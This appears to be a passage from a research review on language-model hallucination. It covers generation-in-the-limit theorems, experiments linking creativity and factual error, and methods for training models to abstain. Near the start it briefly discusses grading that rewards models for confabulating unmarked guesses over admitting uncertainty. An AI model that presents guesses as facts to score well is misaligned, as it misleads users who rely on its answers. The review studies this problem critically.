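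The same formula applies to guesses outside tests. A protein design with an 11% chance of binding is worth trying if the loss from a failure is less than about an eighth of the gain from a success. A lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist may lose far more than a correct citation would have gained. The same model could make both guesses with the same probability of being right, so whether a guess is useful depends partly on how much is lost if it's wrong.

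Of these results, the one about grading most clearly supports the claim that training rewards confabulation, assuming that developers train models to score well on such tests or on rewards that work the same way. It doesn't show that a guess that isn't marked as one is better for anyone than a guess that is. The analysis sorts every response into right, wrong or "I don't know", so it has no separate category for an answer like "perhaps 15 June, but please check". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the analysis treats all errors as equally serious.

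### Producing something valid without knowing the rule

The first results about variety don't involve probabilities. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) describe a game in which an opponent chooses a "language", meaning any infinite set of valid strings, from a numbered list of candidates. The opponent reveals the valid strings one by one, in any order, and must eventually reveal them all. After each string, the generator must produce a new valid one, and it gets no feedback on whether it succeeded.

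A small example, simplified from one of theirs, uses whole numbers instead of words. In all but one of the candidate languages, the valid numbers are those from some starting point upwards, such as 0, 1, 2 and so on, or −5, −4, −3 and so on. In the remaining language, every whole number is valid, including all the negative ones. A generator can always produce a valid new number by adding one to the highest it has seen, since every candidate language continues upwards forever.

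But the generator can't reliably work out which language the opponent chose. If it has seen the numbers from 0 to 1,000, the language might start at 0, or it might start lower and the opponent hasn't revealed those numbers yet. In 1967, Mark Gold proved that no method can always settle on the right language in games like this, even for some simple lists of candidates.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that producing valid strings is much easier than naming the language. For any numbered list, even an infinite one, their method makes only a finite number of mistakes. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarizes the method, which at each turn works roughly as follows:

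1. Take the first few candidates on the list, adding one more each turn, and discard any that conflict with the strings revealed so far.
2. Of those left, keep only the ones that lie entirely inside every remaining candidate above them on the list. This leaves a series of sets, each inside the one before.
3. Produce a new string from the last and smallest set.

After enough turns, the true language is always one of these sets. The last set is then the true language or a part of it, so anything the generator takes from that set is valid.

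A simpler method is to keep the first candidate that nothing has ruled out, but this can fail forever. If the first candidate contains all strings and the true language contains only those of even length, no valid string will ever show that the candidate is too large.

The successful method avoids this problem by being cautious, but as a result it may use only a very narrow part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare its early mistakes to hallucination and its later narrowness to mode collapse, in which a generator keeps producing the same few kinds of output. They asked whether any method could avoid both, and *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) also takes up that question.

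### Why consistency and breadth conflict

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that for most interesting lists of languages the answer is no. In their version, the generator learns from random valid examples instead of an opponent's choices. They define the two goals as follows:

- A generator is consistent if, as the number of examples grows, the probability that it can produce anything invalid or already seen falls to zero.
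- It has breadth if the probability that it can produce every valid string it hasn't seen rises to one.

Their theorem covers every list of languages for which Gold's task of naming the right one is impossible. For such a list, no generator can have both consistency and breadth if there is a procedure for deciding which strings it can produce. They prove that any generator that writes one token at a time, including an ordinary language model, meets this condition. Later proofs removed the condition for a closely related class of lists. Consistency without breadth is possible for every numbered list of languages, and the chance of error can fall exponentially as the generator sees more examples.

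The game with whole numbers shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose the opponent reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the valid numbers really start at 0, a generator with both properties must eventually cover all the numbers from 0 upwards and exclude −1. Once it does, the opponent reveals −1 and continues upwards. The generator must now extend its range to −1 and exclude −2. Once it has, the opponent reveals −2.

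If this goes on forever, every whole number turns out to be valid, and the generator has repeatedly left out valid numbers. If it had included all the negative numbers from the start, the opponent could have stopped at 0, and the generator would have been wrong forever.

A sensible compromise is to cover everything from the lowest number seen so far upwards. This never includes an invalid number, and it eventually matches the language exactly if the language has a starting point. If every whole number is valid, it always leaves out infinitely many, although it eventually covers each one. How serious a failure this is depends on how much breadth someone needs. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a later method, found by Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei, that makes only finitely many errors on any numbered list and still produces at least half of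 the language, by a measure of long-run coverage. No method can guarantee more, because a generator gets no credit for strings that the opponent has already revealed.

The definitions of consistency and breadth also don't account for how likely each string is. A model that gives every possible string at least a tiny probability has perfect breadth even if it almost always writes the same sentence, and it fails consistency even if it almost never writes a falsehood. Kalai and Vempala note that many language models do give every string some probability, which is why they studied the rate of hallucination instead. The conflict between consistency and breadth therefore doesn't predict how much variety a real chatbot would lose if it made half as many errors.

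A "valid" output doesn't have to be true. If a user asks for a short story, any acceptable story is valid, even if its events are invented. A model that wrote a wide range of stories and never misstated a birthday would be broad in one task and accurate in another. Nothing in the theorem implies that training the model to be accurate about birthdays should narrow its range of stories. If the range does narrow in practice, the cause is how the training works, and the effect has to be measured by experiment.

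The theorem does support a limited claim, that errors are a by-product of broad coverage. A generator that learns only from valid examples must produce some errors if it is to cover everything that might be valid. These errors are the strings in its range that turn out to be invalid, and they don't help it find valid ones.

### What examples of errors change

The conflict disappears if the generator also receives labelled examples of invalid strings. In the game with whole numbers, if the opponent labels 0 as valid and −1 as invalid, the generator can infer that the numbers start at 0. It can then cover the whole language without errors.

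In Gold's general argument, the generator goes down the list of candidates and adopts the first that agrees with all the labelled examples so far. Any wrong candidate differs from the true language on at least one string, and the generator drops that candidate when the string's label appears. The true language has a definite place on the list, so after finitely many changes the generator reaches it, or an identical copy, and stays there. The labels also solve the problem of the candidate that was too large, because an invalid string of odd length would rule it out. Kalavasis and colleagues show that with both kinds of example, consistency and breadth are possible for every numbered list of languages.

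They see this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback, where people or programs mark some of a model's answers as bad. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because the theorem assumes that labels are always right and that the examples eventually rule out every wrong candidate. Real feedback covers only a small fraction of possible answers, and raters miss errors, especially coherent ones. Negative examples also work best when errors follow a pattern that the model can learn, and a label on one wrong birthday gives almost no information about anyone else's.

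Even so, this result counts against the idea that truth and variety inherently conflict. The obstacle to having both is a lack of information about the boundary between valid and invalid outputs, and the right kind of information removes it.

### Allowing a steady rate of errors

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game allows only a finite number of mistakes, but real models keep making them. In July 2026, Panigrahi and colleagues asked what becomes possible if a generator may keep making errors forever, as long as their long-run share of its output stays below a limit, β. A β of 0.05 would allow an error on one turn in 20.

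If the languages can be put in a numbered list, a generator needs to make only finitely many errors. The new results concern collections too large to number, even with an infinite list. A generator can handle some of these only if it may make infinitely many errors, even if the share of errors shrinks to zero. For every error rate β above zero, there is a collection that a generator can handle at that rate but not at any lower one. If the language could be any infinite set of positive whole numbers, an opponent can ensure that the generator never produces a valid number.

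Tolerating errors doesn't always allow more variety. Panigrahi and colleagues describe a collection of languages for which a generator can produce valid strings with finitely many errors, but only from a vanishingly small part of the language. Even allowing a 100% error rate doesn't let it cover more.

Their simplest example shows what the permitted errors do. Imagine a tree that forks in two at every step. The first point on any path holds one string, the second two, the third three, and so on. The valid strings are those along one endless path, which the opponent chooses. When the opponent reveals a string, every other string at the same point must be valid too, so the generator can safely produce one of those. The generator has to guess which way the path goes next only when the opponent has revealed every string at a point, and the opponent can then always choose the other way.

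These moments become rarer as the points get larger. The first 100 points contain 5,050 strings in total, so the generator has to guess at most 100 times in 5,050 turns, or about 2% of the time. After 1,000 points the figure is about 0.2%. But the errors never stop, and Panigrahi and colleagues prove that no method could stop them.

The generator's few errors do not help it produce all the valid strings. It learns nothing from a wrong guess, because it gets no feedback, and the opponent's next string reveals the path anyway. It guesses only because the rules require it to produce a string on every turn. If it could abstain at forks, it could produce the same valid strings without making any errors.

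## Whether reducing fabrication reduces creativity

The theorems about breadth don't predict how much variety a real model would lose by making fewer errors, so researchers have tried to measure this loss. Some change how a model writes and measure both its errors and its creativity. Others apply a known method for reducing hallucination and measure only creativity.

### More randomness or looser instructions

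At each step a model gives every possible next word a probability, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called the temperature makes unlikely words more common. In *Shakespearean Sparks*, He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) tried two temperatures on four of Meta's Llama models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They asked factual questions with at least three accepted answers, 50 times each. They measured hallucination as the share of wrong answers and creativity as the number of different right answers. Raising Llama 3-8B's temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased both.

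A language model is a stack of layers, each of which revises the output of the one before. He and colleagues also took answers from every layer, not just the last. At the higher temperature, layer 8 of 32 in Llama 2-7B gave the best balance between the two measures on both sets of questions they used. They suggest that the final layer isn't always the best one for creative work.

This is a very narrow idea of creativity, as they acknowledge. One trivia question is which canal joins the North Sea at Brunsbüttel. A model that sometimes answers "Kiel Canal" and sometimes gives the canal's German name may get credit for two creative answers. Sampling more randomly also tends to produce both more kinds of right answer and more wrong ones, but the wrong answers don't help the model find the right ones.

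Changing the instructions had a different effect. In *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked six models for short answers to 100 open-ended problems in ten scientific fields. Other language models graded the answers, and people checked the classifications. An "intelligent hallucination" scored at least 4 out of 5 for originality and for value, and at least 3 for feasibility. A "defective" one had serious errors and little novelty or use. The table gives the percentage of each kind, intelligent first.

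| Model | Strict prompt | Strict prompt with reference material | Looser prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4 / 3.2 | 9.8 / 2.2 | 22.2 / 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.6 / 1.2 | 49.0 / 0.2 | 71.1 / 0.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.9 / 5.0 | 1.7 / 3.5 | 8.3 / 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 9.6 / 1.3 | 7.9 / 0.1 | 18.6 / 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.2 / 8.7 | 4.7 / 5.8 | 6.3 / 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.0 / 1.7 | 4.8 / 1.3 | 10.4 / 1.2 |

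Reference material reduced both inventive and defective answers in all six models, and so did a lower temperature in the five models where it could be adjusted. But the looser prompt, which encouraged innovation, produced more inventive answers and fewer defective ones in all six, so the two don't have to rise and fall together. Average feasibility did drop slightly in every model under the looser prompt.

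The label "intelligent hallucination" is misleading because it could apply to an answer that contains nothing false, such as a sound and original proposal. The definitions also make it hard for one answer to be both intelligent and defective, so a serious error in a bold idea might not count as a downside of boldness.

### Three remedies for hallucination

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (December 2025), Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues tested how three existing methods for reducing hallucination affect creativity. They expected all three to reduce it.

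The first remedy is self-verification. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check the draft, answers them and then revises.

The second, layer contrast, finds the early layer whose prediction for each word differs most from the final layer's. It then subtracts the early prediction from the final one, which favours words that became more likely between the two layers. The idea is that later layers contribute more of the factual knowledge.

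The third is retrieval. A search program finds the three most relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt.

Banerjee and colleagues used two kinds of task. In one, models solved programming problems while avoiding a growing list of banned techniques. The researchers measured divergent creativity as the share of a program's techniques that didn't appear in about 30 human solutions to the same problem. In the other, models revised stories to meet up to 39 requirements, and the researchers measured how seldom a story repeated sequences of two, three or four words.

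| Remedy | Unusual techniques in programs | Varied wording in stories |
|---|---|---|
| Self-verification | Llama 1B up by as much as 12.5%, Llama 8B and Qwen up 2–4%, Mistral between −3% and +2% | Llama 1B and 8B up about 5–8%, Mistral up about 2% |
| Layer contrast | Mostly down 0.5–2.5% | Llama 1B down by as much as 8%, Llama 8B and Mistral down 2–3% |
| Retrieval | Between −5% and +3% | Not tested |

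These changes are relative to each model's usual score, so a 5% rise would move a score from 0.60 to 0.63. None of the remedies had much effect on convergent creativity, meaning how well the programs and stories met their requirements.

The study doesn't report factual accuracy for any of these runs. The remedies had reduced hallucination in earlier work, but we can't tell whether they did so here. A story about invented people contains few facts to get wrong, and a mistake in a program is usually a bug rather than a false factual claim. The results therefore show the side effects of three techniques on tasks with little risk of hallucination.

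The retrieval result is especially weak evidence. The programming problems were framed as short stories and the documents were mostly technical, so the search may have found nothing useful. Self-verification gives a model a second attempt as well as a check. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare it with a plain request to rewrite the draft.

Banerjee and colleagues investigated why layer contrast might reduce variety. They trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether it was about to write an unusual program, and early layers gave the best predictions. Subtracting an early layer may therefore remove some of what makes a solution unusual. When they kept the layer contrast but boosted the five most predictive layers and suppressed the five least predictive, divergent creativity rose in Llama and Qwen with no loss in convergent creativity.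 This modified method might provide both accuracy and variety, but they didn't test whether it still reduced hallucination.

### Disabling the parts that help with stories

In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) made changes inside Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and measured how each change affected both creativity and factual accuracy.

Their first method was ablation, which means disabling part of a model to find out what it contributes. They replaced a component's output with its average output, so that the component no longer responded to the particular text. Some components were attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. The rest were quarters of the blocks that process each word separately. The experiment went as follows:

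1. Disable each component on its own while the model writes stories, and record how much its scores fall on two tests of creative writing.
2. Combine the two rankings and take the ten components that mattered most.
3. Disable each of the ten in turn while the model answers 2,000 questions from each of two sets of factual questions.
4. Compare the changes in accuracy with those from disabling 200 components chosen at random.

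In both models, disabling some of the ten improved accuracy much more than a typical random ablation did. With one attention head disabled, Llama stopped naming Greedo as the slug-like gangster in *Star Wars* and correctly named Jabba the Hutt. The changes hardly affected how well the models predicted ordinary text or how long their answers were, so general damage or shorter replies don't explain the gains.

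The second method was steering. Glazer and colleagues had each model write stories from 50 sets of three words, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that asked for creativity. They called the average difference in internal activity between the two kinds of story a "creativity direction", and added or subtracted multiples of it while the model wrote. The table gives accuracy on trivia questions and "surprise", which measures how much the meaning shifts from one sentence of a story to the next.

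| Steering | Llama accuracy | Llama surprise | Qwen accuracy | Qwen surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (away from creativity) | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| None | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1.5 | 47.1% | 0.049 | 38.3% | 0.077 |
| +2 (towards creativity) | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

Steering away from creativity raised accuracy by four or five points and lowered the surprise score by about a quarter. Random damage to the model probably wouldn't raise accuracy, so this is evidence that the two are linked. Steering toward creativity lowered accuracy with little or no gain in surprise. At +1.5, both models were less accurate and their stories were slightly less surprising. At +2, Qwen had lost 11 points of accuracy for a 5% rise in surprise.

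Finally, Glazer and colleagues built an "error direction" from the difference between a model's activity on wrong and right trivia answers. Its cosine similarity with the creativity direction was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, and two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0.

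Steering both models in the factual direction lowered their scores on two standard tests of divergent creativity by between 1% and 11%. One test is to list unusual uses for everyday objects, and the other is to name words that are as unrelated as possible.

### How strong the evidence for a built-in trade-off is

Glazer and colleagues conclude that the trade-off results from how these models represent and generate text, not just from how people prompt them. The experiments show that some of the same mechanisms affect both stories and trivia, but it is much less clear whether every model has to give up one to get the other.

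Both models are small and date from 2024. The paper also reports ablation results only for those of the ten components that clearly beat the random ones. Its examples of corrected answers come from four components in Llama and five in Qwen. If about that many passed, the results are unlikely to be luck. But it would also mean that about half of the components that matter most for creativity had no clear connection with errors, and that the average effect of all ten is smaller than the published gains.

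Comparing against random components is also a fairly weak test, because many components probably don't matter much for anything. All the components in the examples come from layers 10 to 17, around the middle of each model. A harder test would compare against components from the same layers that matter just as much for some other skill, such as following complicated instructions.

Some of the errors weren't fabrications in any ordinary sense, because the scoring required a match with an accepted answer. When Qwen was asked in which decade the New Model Army was created, it first said "1645", which is the right year but isn't a decade. Asked what hobble, pencil and dirndl are types of, it said "clothing", when the accepted answer was "skirt". Part of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from answering exactly what was asked.

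Even the genuine corrections fix only one kind of error. Disabling a component can't give a model new information, so if Llama can name Jabba the Hutt afterwards, it presumably already had the information. Kim and colleagues would call its first answer a semantic illusion. A confabulation about Adam Kalai's birthday is different because the model has no right answer for ablation to recover.

The models also had no way to abstain. The prompt required an answer in a single word or phrase, so accuracy could improve only when a right answer replaced a wrong one. The experiment didn't test how learning to say "I don't know" affects a model's stories.

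The creativity direction may also partly represent avoiding the obvious rather than creativity in general, because the creative prompts used to build it ruled out the most obvious storyline. For example, a story using the words "petrol", "diesel" and "pump" couldn't be about filling up a vehicle. Avoiding the obvious could lower accuracy in a trivia quiz, where the obvious answer is often right.

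The cosine similarities are open to a similar doubt. As a control, Glazer and colleagues used a direction for positive and negative feeling in film reviews, which should have nothing to do with creativity or errors. In Llama, its similarity to both was close to zero. In Qwen, it was −0.46 with creativity and −0.39 with errors, so directions in Qwen can be fairly strongly aligned without having any special connection. The 0.74 is still larger, but it is weaker evidence of a special connection than it would be if the control had been near zero.

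### What the creativity scores measure

Earlier research found that surprise scores correlate with experts' judgments of creativity. But a story that jumps from a petrol station to a wedding to a volcano would score well even if the jumps made no sense, and a story with a clever twist told in similar words might score badly. When steering lowers surprise by a quarter, the stories may have become duller or just more coherent.

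The measures in the study by Banerjee and colleagues have similar gaps. A story can avoid repeating phrases and still have an unoriginal plot. The score for unusual programming techniques doesn't require the program to work, so a model could raise it with code that fails every test.

*CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, July 2026) shows how badly an automatic score can mislead. It compared two ways of making six small models more creative. One was steering, and the other permanently strengthened the weights that mattered more for prompts like "Surprise me" than for prompts like "Be precise". On the test that asks for unrelated words, the two methods were practically equal, with average scores around the 94th percentile of human results.

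The researchers then had 720 people rate the models' unusual uses for objects and their ideas for game-show challenges. Strengthening the weights made the responses more original on both tasks, but steering did not reliably improve them. People also found the more original uses, such as turning a hollowed-out book into a giant marimba, less useful.

Glazer and colleagues relied on automatic scores, and much of their evidence came from steering. Their conclusions about creativity would be better supported if human readers had preferred the stories the model wrote before its accuracy improved.

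### A fiction mode

The shared direction may also have a less pessimistic explanation: it could mark the difference between storytelling and reference writing. Trivia errors would then increase when the storytelling mode is partly active while the model answers factual questions. A developer could reduce these errors by turning the mode off when a user wants facts, without removing it from the model.

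Glazer and colleagues come close to this view. They suggest that story-style invention may carry over into tasks where it is unwanted, and that future models could separate the two modes through context, training or different internal routes. If that worked, the trade-off would be a property of current models rather than a limit on what a model can do.

Their experiments can't settle the question, because they made the same fixed change whether the model was writing a story or answering a question. Their figures suggest that the loss of creativity would be easy to avoid. A program that steered the model away from creativity only for trivia questions would raise accuracy by four or five points and leave the stories unchanged.

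Such a switch would be much harder to use when one piece of writing needs both modes. A novel set in London in 1645 needs invented characters and real battles, sometimes in the same sentence. A research proposal needs a new idea and accurate references. None of these experiments tests how well a model can keep invention and fact apart in such writing.

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) gives an early version of this explanation, based on small models trained on sums attributed to four imaginary agents. In one version of the training data, the agents formed recognizable groups, including a truthful one, while in the other, each agent was truthful about different operations. A simple classifier then tried to predict from a model's activity whether its next answer would be true. When the sum used an operation the classifier hadn't seen, its predictions were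 reliable only for models trained on the first version. So a model may learn truthfulness partly as a trait of the kind of speaker it is imitating.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Google's Gemma 3, mainly the 27-billion-parameter version. They found a direction that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, then put different conversations before the questions and checked whether it still did so.

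After a role-play in which the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god, the direction flipped for questions about chakras, so that false answers looked true. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to zero, but on general science questions it fell only from 99% to 95%. After a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, hardly anything changed, even for questions about the story's subject.

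This supports part of the fiction-mode explanation. A model can have an invented story in its context and still distinguish true statements from false ones, provided the text is clearly a story. But the chakra result doesn't look like one switch for the whole model, since the change was mostly limited to the role-play's topic. Lampinen and colleagues didn't measure creativity, and they tested the model after the story, not while it was writing one.

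They also found that steering in the same direction can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Glazer's experiment took a direction found in stories and applied it to trivia, where it may therefore have a different effect. The small models are also a concern. Gemma's 4-billion-parameter version changed little with context and its larger versions changed much more, so a 7-billion-parameter model may be a poor guide to how well a large one can switch modes.

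A model that can switch between inventing and stating facts also has to do so at the right time. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), models answered multiple-choice questions about invented concepts. When asked directly whether a passage described a real concept, they could often tell that it didn't. But when they had to answer a question about the same kind of passage, they were much less likely to choose the option saying the concept didn't exist.

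### Why the studies disagree

Banerjee and colleagues found that one remedy for hallucination increased variety, while Glazer and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and creativity. The most likely reason is that the two groups intervened at different stages. Self-verification checks the model's ideas afterwards without changing how it produces them. Ablation and steering change how the model produces every word, whatever the task. Layer contrast, the remedy that reduced variety, does this too.

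This fits the proposal by Marinsek and colleagues that people produce explanations with one set of processes and reject bad ones with another. For models, it is still only a hypothesis. The two studies used different measures and found creativity in different parts of the model, one mostly in early layers and the other around the middle. Testing the hypothesis would mean applying self-verification, layer contrast and steering to one model, adjusting each until it removed the same number of factual errors, and having people judge the stories.

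A third study seems to contradict the trade-off. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) call imagination an "antidote" to hallucination. They gave 79 models the same 80 tasks, such as writing a story from a fact sheet or solving a practical problem with a few tools, and scored each response for both imagination and hallucination. Of 189 comparisons between types of imagination and types of hallucination, 23 passed their statistical tests, and in 22 of those the more imaginative models hallucinated less.

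Much of this negative correlation may come from the study's definition of imagination. In most of the comparisons, a new idea earned full credit only if the prompt supported it, so an unsupported detail could count against a model twice. Six of the 22 negative links appeared without that adjustment. But when people rated the same responses, the overall correlation was only −0.14, compared with −0.41 for the automatic scores. That is too weak to conclude that imagination reduces fabrication, but it also gives no sign that more imaginative models fabricate more.

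A comparison between models can't rule out a trade-off within a single model. Good typists are faster and more accurate than bad ones, but any one typist makes more mistakes when they speed up. In the same way, a better model may beat a worse one at both imagination and accuracy, and still get worse at one when a researcher pushes it to improve at the other.

Tang and colleagues also asked their raters whether the unsupported content was acceptable in its context. The raters accepted only about a fifth of it, and the share was about the same for every type of hallucination. So even when a task called for imagination, the raters thought it didn't allow most of the unsupported content.

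### Variety lost for other reasons

Models can lose variety without becoming more truthful. Post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions tends to make its answers to open-ended questions more alike (mode collapse). This can happen even when a model lists uses for a brick, where there are hardly any facts to get wrong, so not all of the lost variety results from making models more accurate.

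Some of the lost variety seems to be recoverable. Schapiro and colleagues reduced mode collapse on all three of their tasks by strengthening existing weights, without new training. However, they also report evidence that divergent thinking and factual reasoning can't be separated cleanly in a model's weights. This supports the idea that the two share mechanisms, and suggests that recovering variety this way may reduce accuracy.

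Most of the models in these experiments had already been through post-training, so the effects of ablation, steering and the three remedies were in addition to whatever variety post-training had removed. Comparing a raw pretrained model with a finished chatbot would combine the loss from post-training with the loss from reducing fabrication. To measure the second loss alone, researchers would need two copies of the same model with the same amount of post-training, only one of which had been trained to fabricate less.

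## What models lose when trained to say they do not know

Several groups have trained similar copies of a model and taught only some of them to abstain. Most of this work used factual questions and models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The groups counted right and wrong answers and didn't judge stories, so their results don't show whether learning to abstain affects creativity.

### Relabelled answers and three-way rewards

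One way to teach abstention is to change the training examples. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, had a model answer each training question 256 times. If every answer was wrong, they replaced the correct answer with "I don't know", then trained the model on the edited data. This is a version of R-Tuning. The labels fit only the model that produced them, so another model needs its own.

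Changing a small share of training examples can make a model abstain more often. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated which examples in a training set most affected how readily a model abstains. In one such example, a user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response describes similarities anyway. The researchers rewrote the responses to 2.5% of the examples as abstentions. The retrained models abstained on more unanswerable questions, and the increase was larger than when they rewrote random examples. They report no damage to the models' other abilities.

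The other way to train a model to say it does not know is to change the reward. Wei and colleagues gave a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. During training, the model writes several responses to each question, and the program reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every response is wrong or an abstention, the abstentions score above average, so the model learns to abstain on similar questions. If more responses are right than wrong, the abstentions score below average and become rarer.

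The table shows how two models performed on four sets of factual questions without access to documents. The figures are averages per 100 questions, and the models abstained on the rest.

| Training | Llama 3.1-8B: right / wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 53.1 | 22.7 / 61.4 |
| Relabelled examples | 19.9 / 33.5 | 9.8 / 11.3 |
| Reward that treats abstaining as an error | 36.7 / 63.3 | 28.6 / 70.6 |
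| Reward of +1, 0 and −1 | 31.0 / 20.5 | 18.6 / 12.9 |

The last two rows are the closest to a fair comparison, because only the reward differs. With the three-way reward, Llama gave about 6 fewer right answers per 100 questions and 43 fewer wrong ones. Qwen gave 10 fewer right answers and 58 fewer wrong ones. Some of the lost right answers were probably lucky guesses.

Relabelling worked much worse for Llama. It cut coverage from 85% to 53%, but about 63% of the remaining answers were wrong, almost exactly the same share as before training. Withholding answers at random would have done about as well. The three-way reward gave similar coverage, 52%, but only 40% of those answers were wrong. So two models that abstain equally often can lose very different numbers of right answers.

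### Comparing models that abstain at different rates

Most scores can't show which of two models is better at abstaining, because a model can reduce its errors by answering fewer questions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two imaginary models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right.

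Out of 10,000 questions, the cautious model gives 495 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and the bold model gives 7,200 right and 800 wrong. If a wrong answer loses *k* times as many points as a right answer earns, the cautious model scores 495 − 5*k* and the bold one 7,200 − 800*k*. The scores are equal when *k* is about 8.4. The bold model scores higher when *k* is below that, as in a pub quiz, and the cautious one scores higher when *k* is above it, as may be the case for a lawyer checking citations. In the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, the break-even point corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 89%.

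Even a lawyer has no reason yet to think the cautious model is better at choosing what to answer, because the bold model might also be right 99% of the time if it gave only its 500 most confident answers.

Zhang and colleagues deal with this by plotting coverage, the share of questions answered, against risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. In what they call selective answering, a model answers every question, and a separate program estimates how likely each answer is to be right and hides those below a cutoff. Raising the cutoff lowers coverage and usually lowers risk, so varying it gives a curve. A model trained to abstain has one coverage and one risk, so it is a single point. The fair comparison is to set the cutoff so that both systems have the same coverage, and then see which has the lower risk.

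### Answering better or choosing better when to abstain

Zhang and colleagues made this comparison in October 2026 with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. They trained copies of the models with the +1, 0 and −1 reward (called TruthRL) and compared them with the original models using selective answering.

At a given coverage *c*, they split the risk into parts:

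risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question. G_ans measures how much training improved the answers. It is the net number of answers that training corrected (wrong answers made right minus right answers made wrong), as a share of the questions answered. G_dis measures how well the trained model chooses which questions to decline. It is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

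The table gives the paper's results for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, converted to counts per 1,000 questions. Both systems answer 727 of the 1,000.

| | Trained to abstain | Selective answering |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the original model | 398 | 398 |
| Errors corrected, minus new ones | 45 | 0 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 235 | 237 |
| Errors remaining | 118 | 161 |
| Right answers withheld | 38 | 36 |

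The trained model's risk was 16%, compared with 22% for selective answering. Its risk was lower only because it had also learned to answer more questions correctly. The two were practically equal at choosing which answers to withhold.

The same was true on average across all nine combinations of model and question set. The original models would have wrongly answered 84.29% of the questions that the trained models declined to answer. For selective answering, the figure was 84.64% when the confidence estimate came from sampling ten more answers and measuring how much their meanings disagreed. With a cruder estimate, based on the probabilities of the words in the answer, it was only 59.47%.

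These percentages overstate how selectively both systems withhold answers. Qwen2.5-7B originally got about 80% of the PopQA questions wrong, so withholding answers at random would have scored about 80% there. The percentages can still be used to estimate over-abstention. The original model had correctly answered about one in six of the withheld questions.

If the advantage of abstention training comes from better answers, developers could train for those directly. Zhang and colleagues rewarded copies of the same models only for right answers, then applied selective answering. They estimated confidence with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. They compared this approach with TruthRL, R-Tuning and a method from *UCPO* (2026) that adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. The table gives the average risk when both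 systems answered the same share of questions.

| Abstention method | Its own risk | Selecting from the original model | Selecting after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (three versions) | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Training for accuracy and selecting answers afterwards beat the three methods by 8.1, 1.5 and 9.4 percentage points. R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than selecting answers from a model with no extra training.

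The new method beat TruthRL in only 17 of 27 comparisons, and its average lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the one reasoning model, where it was 5 points ahead. TruthRL was slightly better on the other two models. The results support the claim that models don't need special training to abstain well, but they don't show that the new method is always better.

*UCPO* reports more favourable results for its own method, which raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on the questions the model answered from 72% to 80%. But that measure doesn't reflect how many questions the model stopped answering. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way on Natural Questions, it answered only 17% of the questions. In one UCPO test that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions, only about a third of the model's abstentions were correct.

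### Why trained models get stuck at one answer rate

An application that drafts quiz questions can tolerate more errors than one that answers medical questions. With selective answering, a developer can use the same model for both and move the cutoff. If the model was instead trained to say it does not know, the developer would have to train a new copy with a different reward, and Zhang and colleagues found that changing the reward had little effect.

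In their version of the reward, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an answer with probability *q* of being right earns 2*q* − 1 on average. If abstaining earns −0.9, a model that maximizes its score should abstain only when *q* is below 5%. The threshold rises to 50% if abstaining earns 0, and to 75% if it earns 0.5.

The trained models, by contrast, answered nearly everything when abstaining earned −1, the same as an error. At −0.9 their coverage dropped abruptly, and further increases in the reward made little difference. Between −0.5 and 0.5, coverage varied by less than five points in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, it rose from 38% to 46% as abstaining became more rewarding, when it should have fallen.

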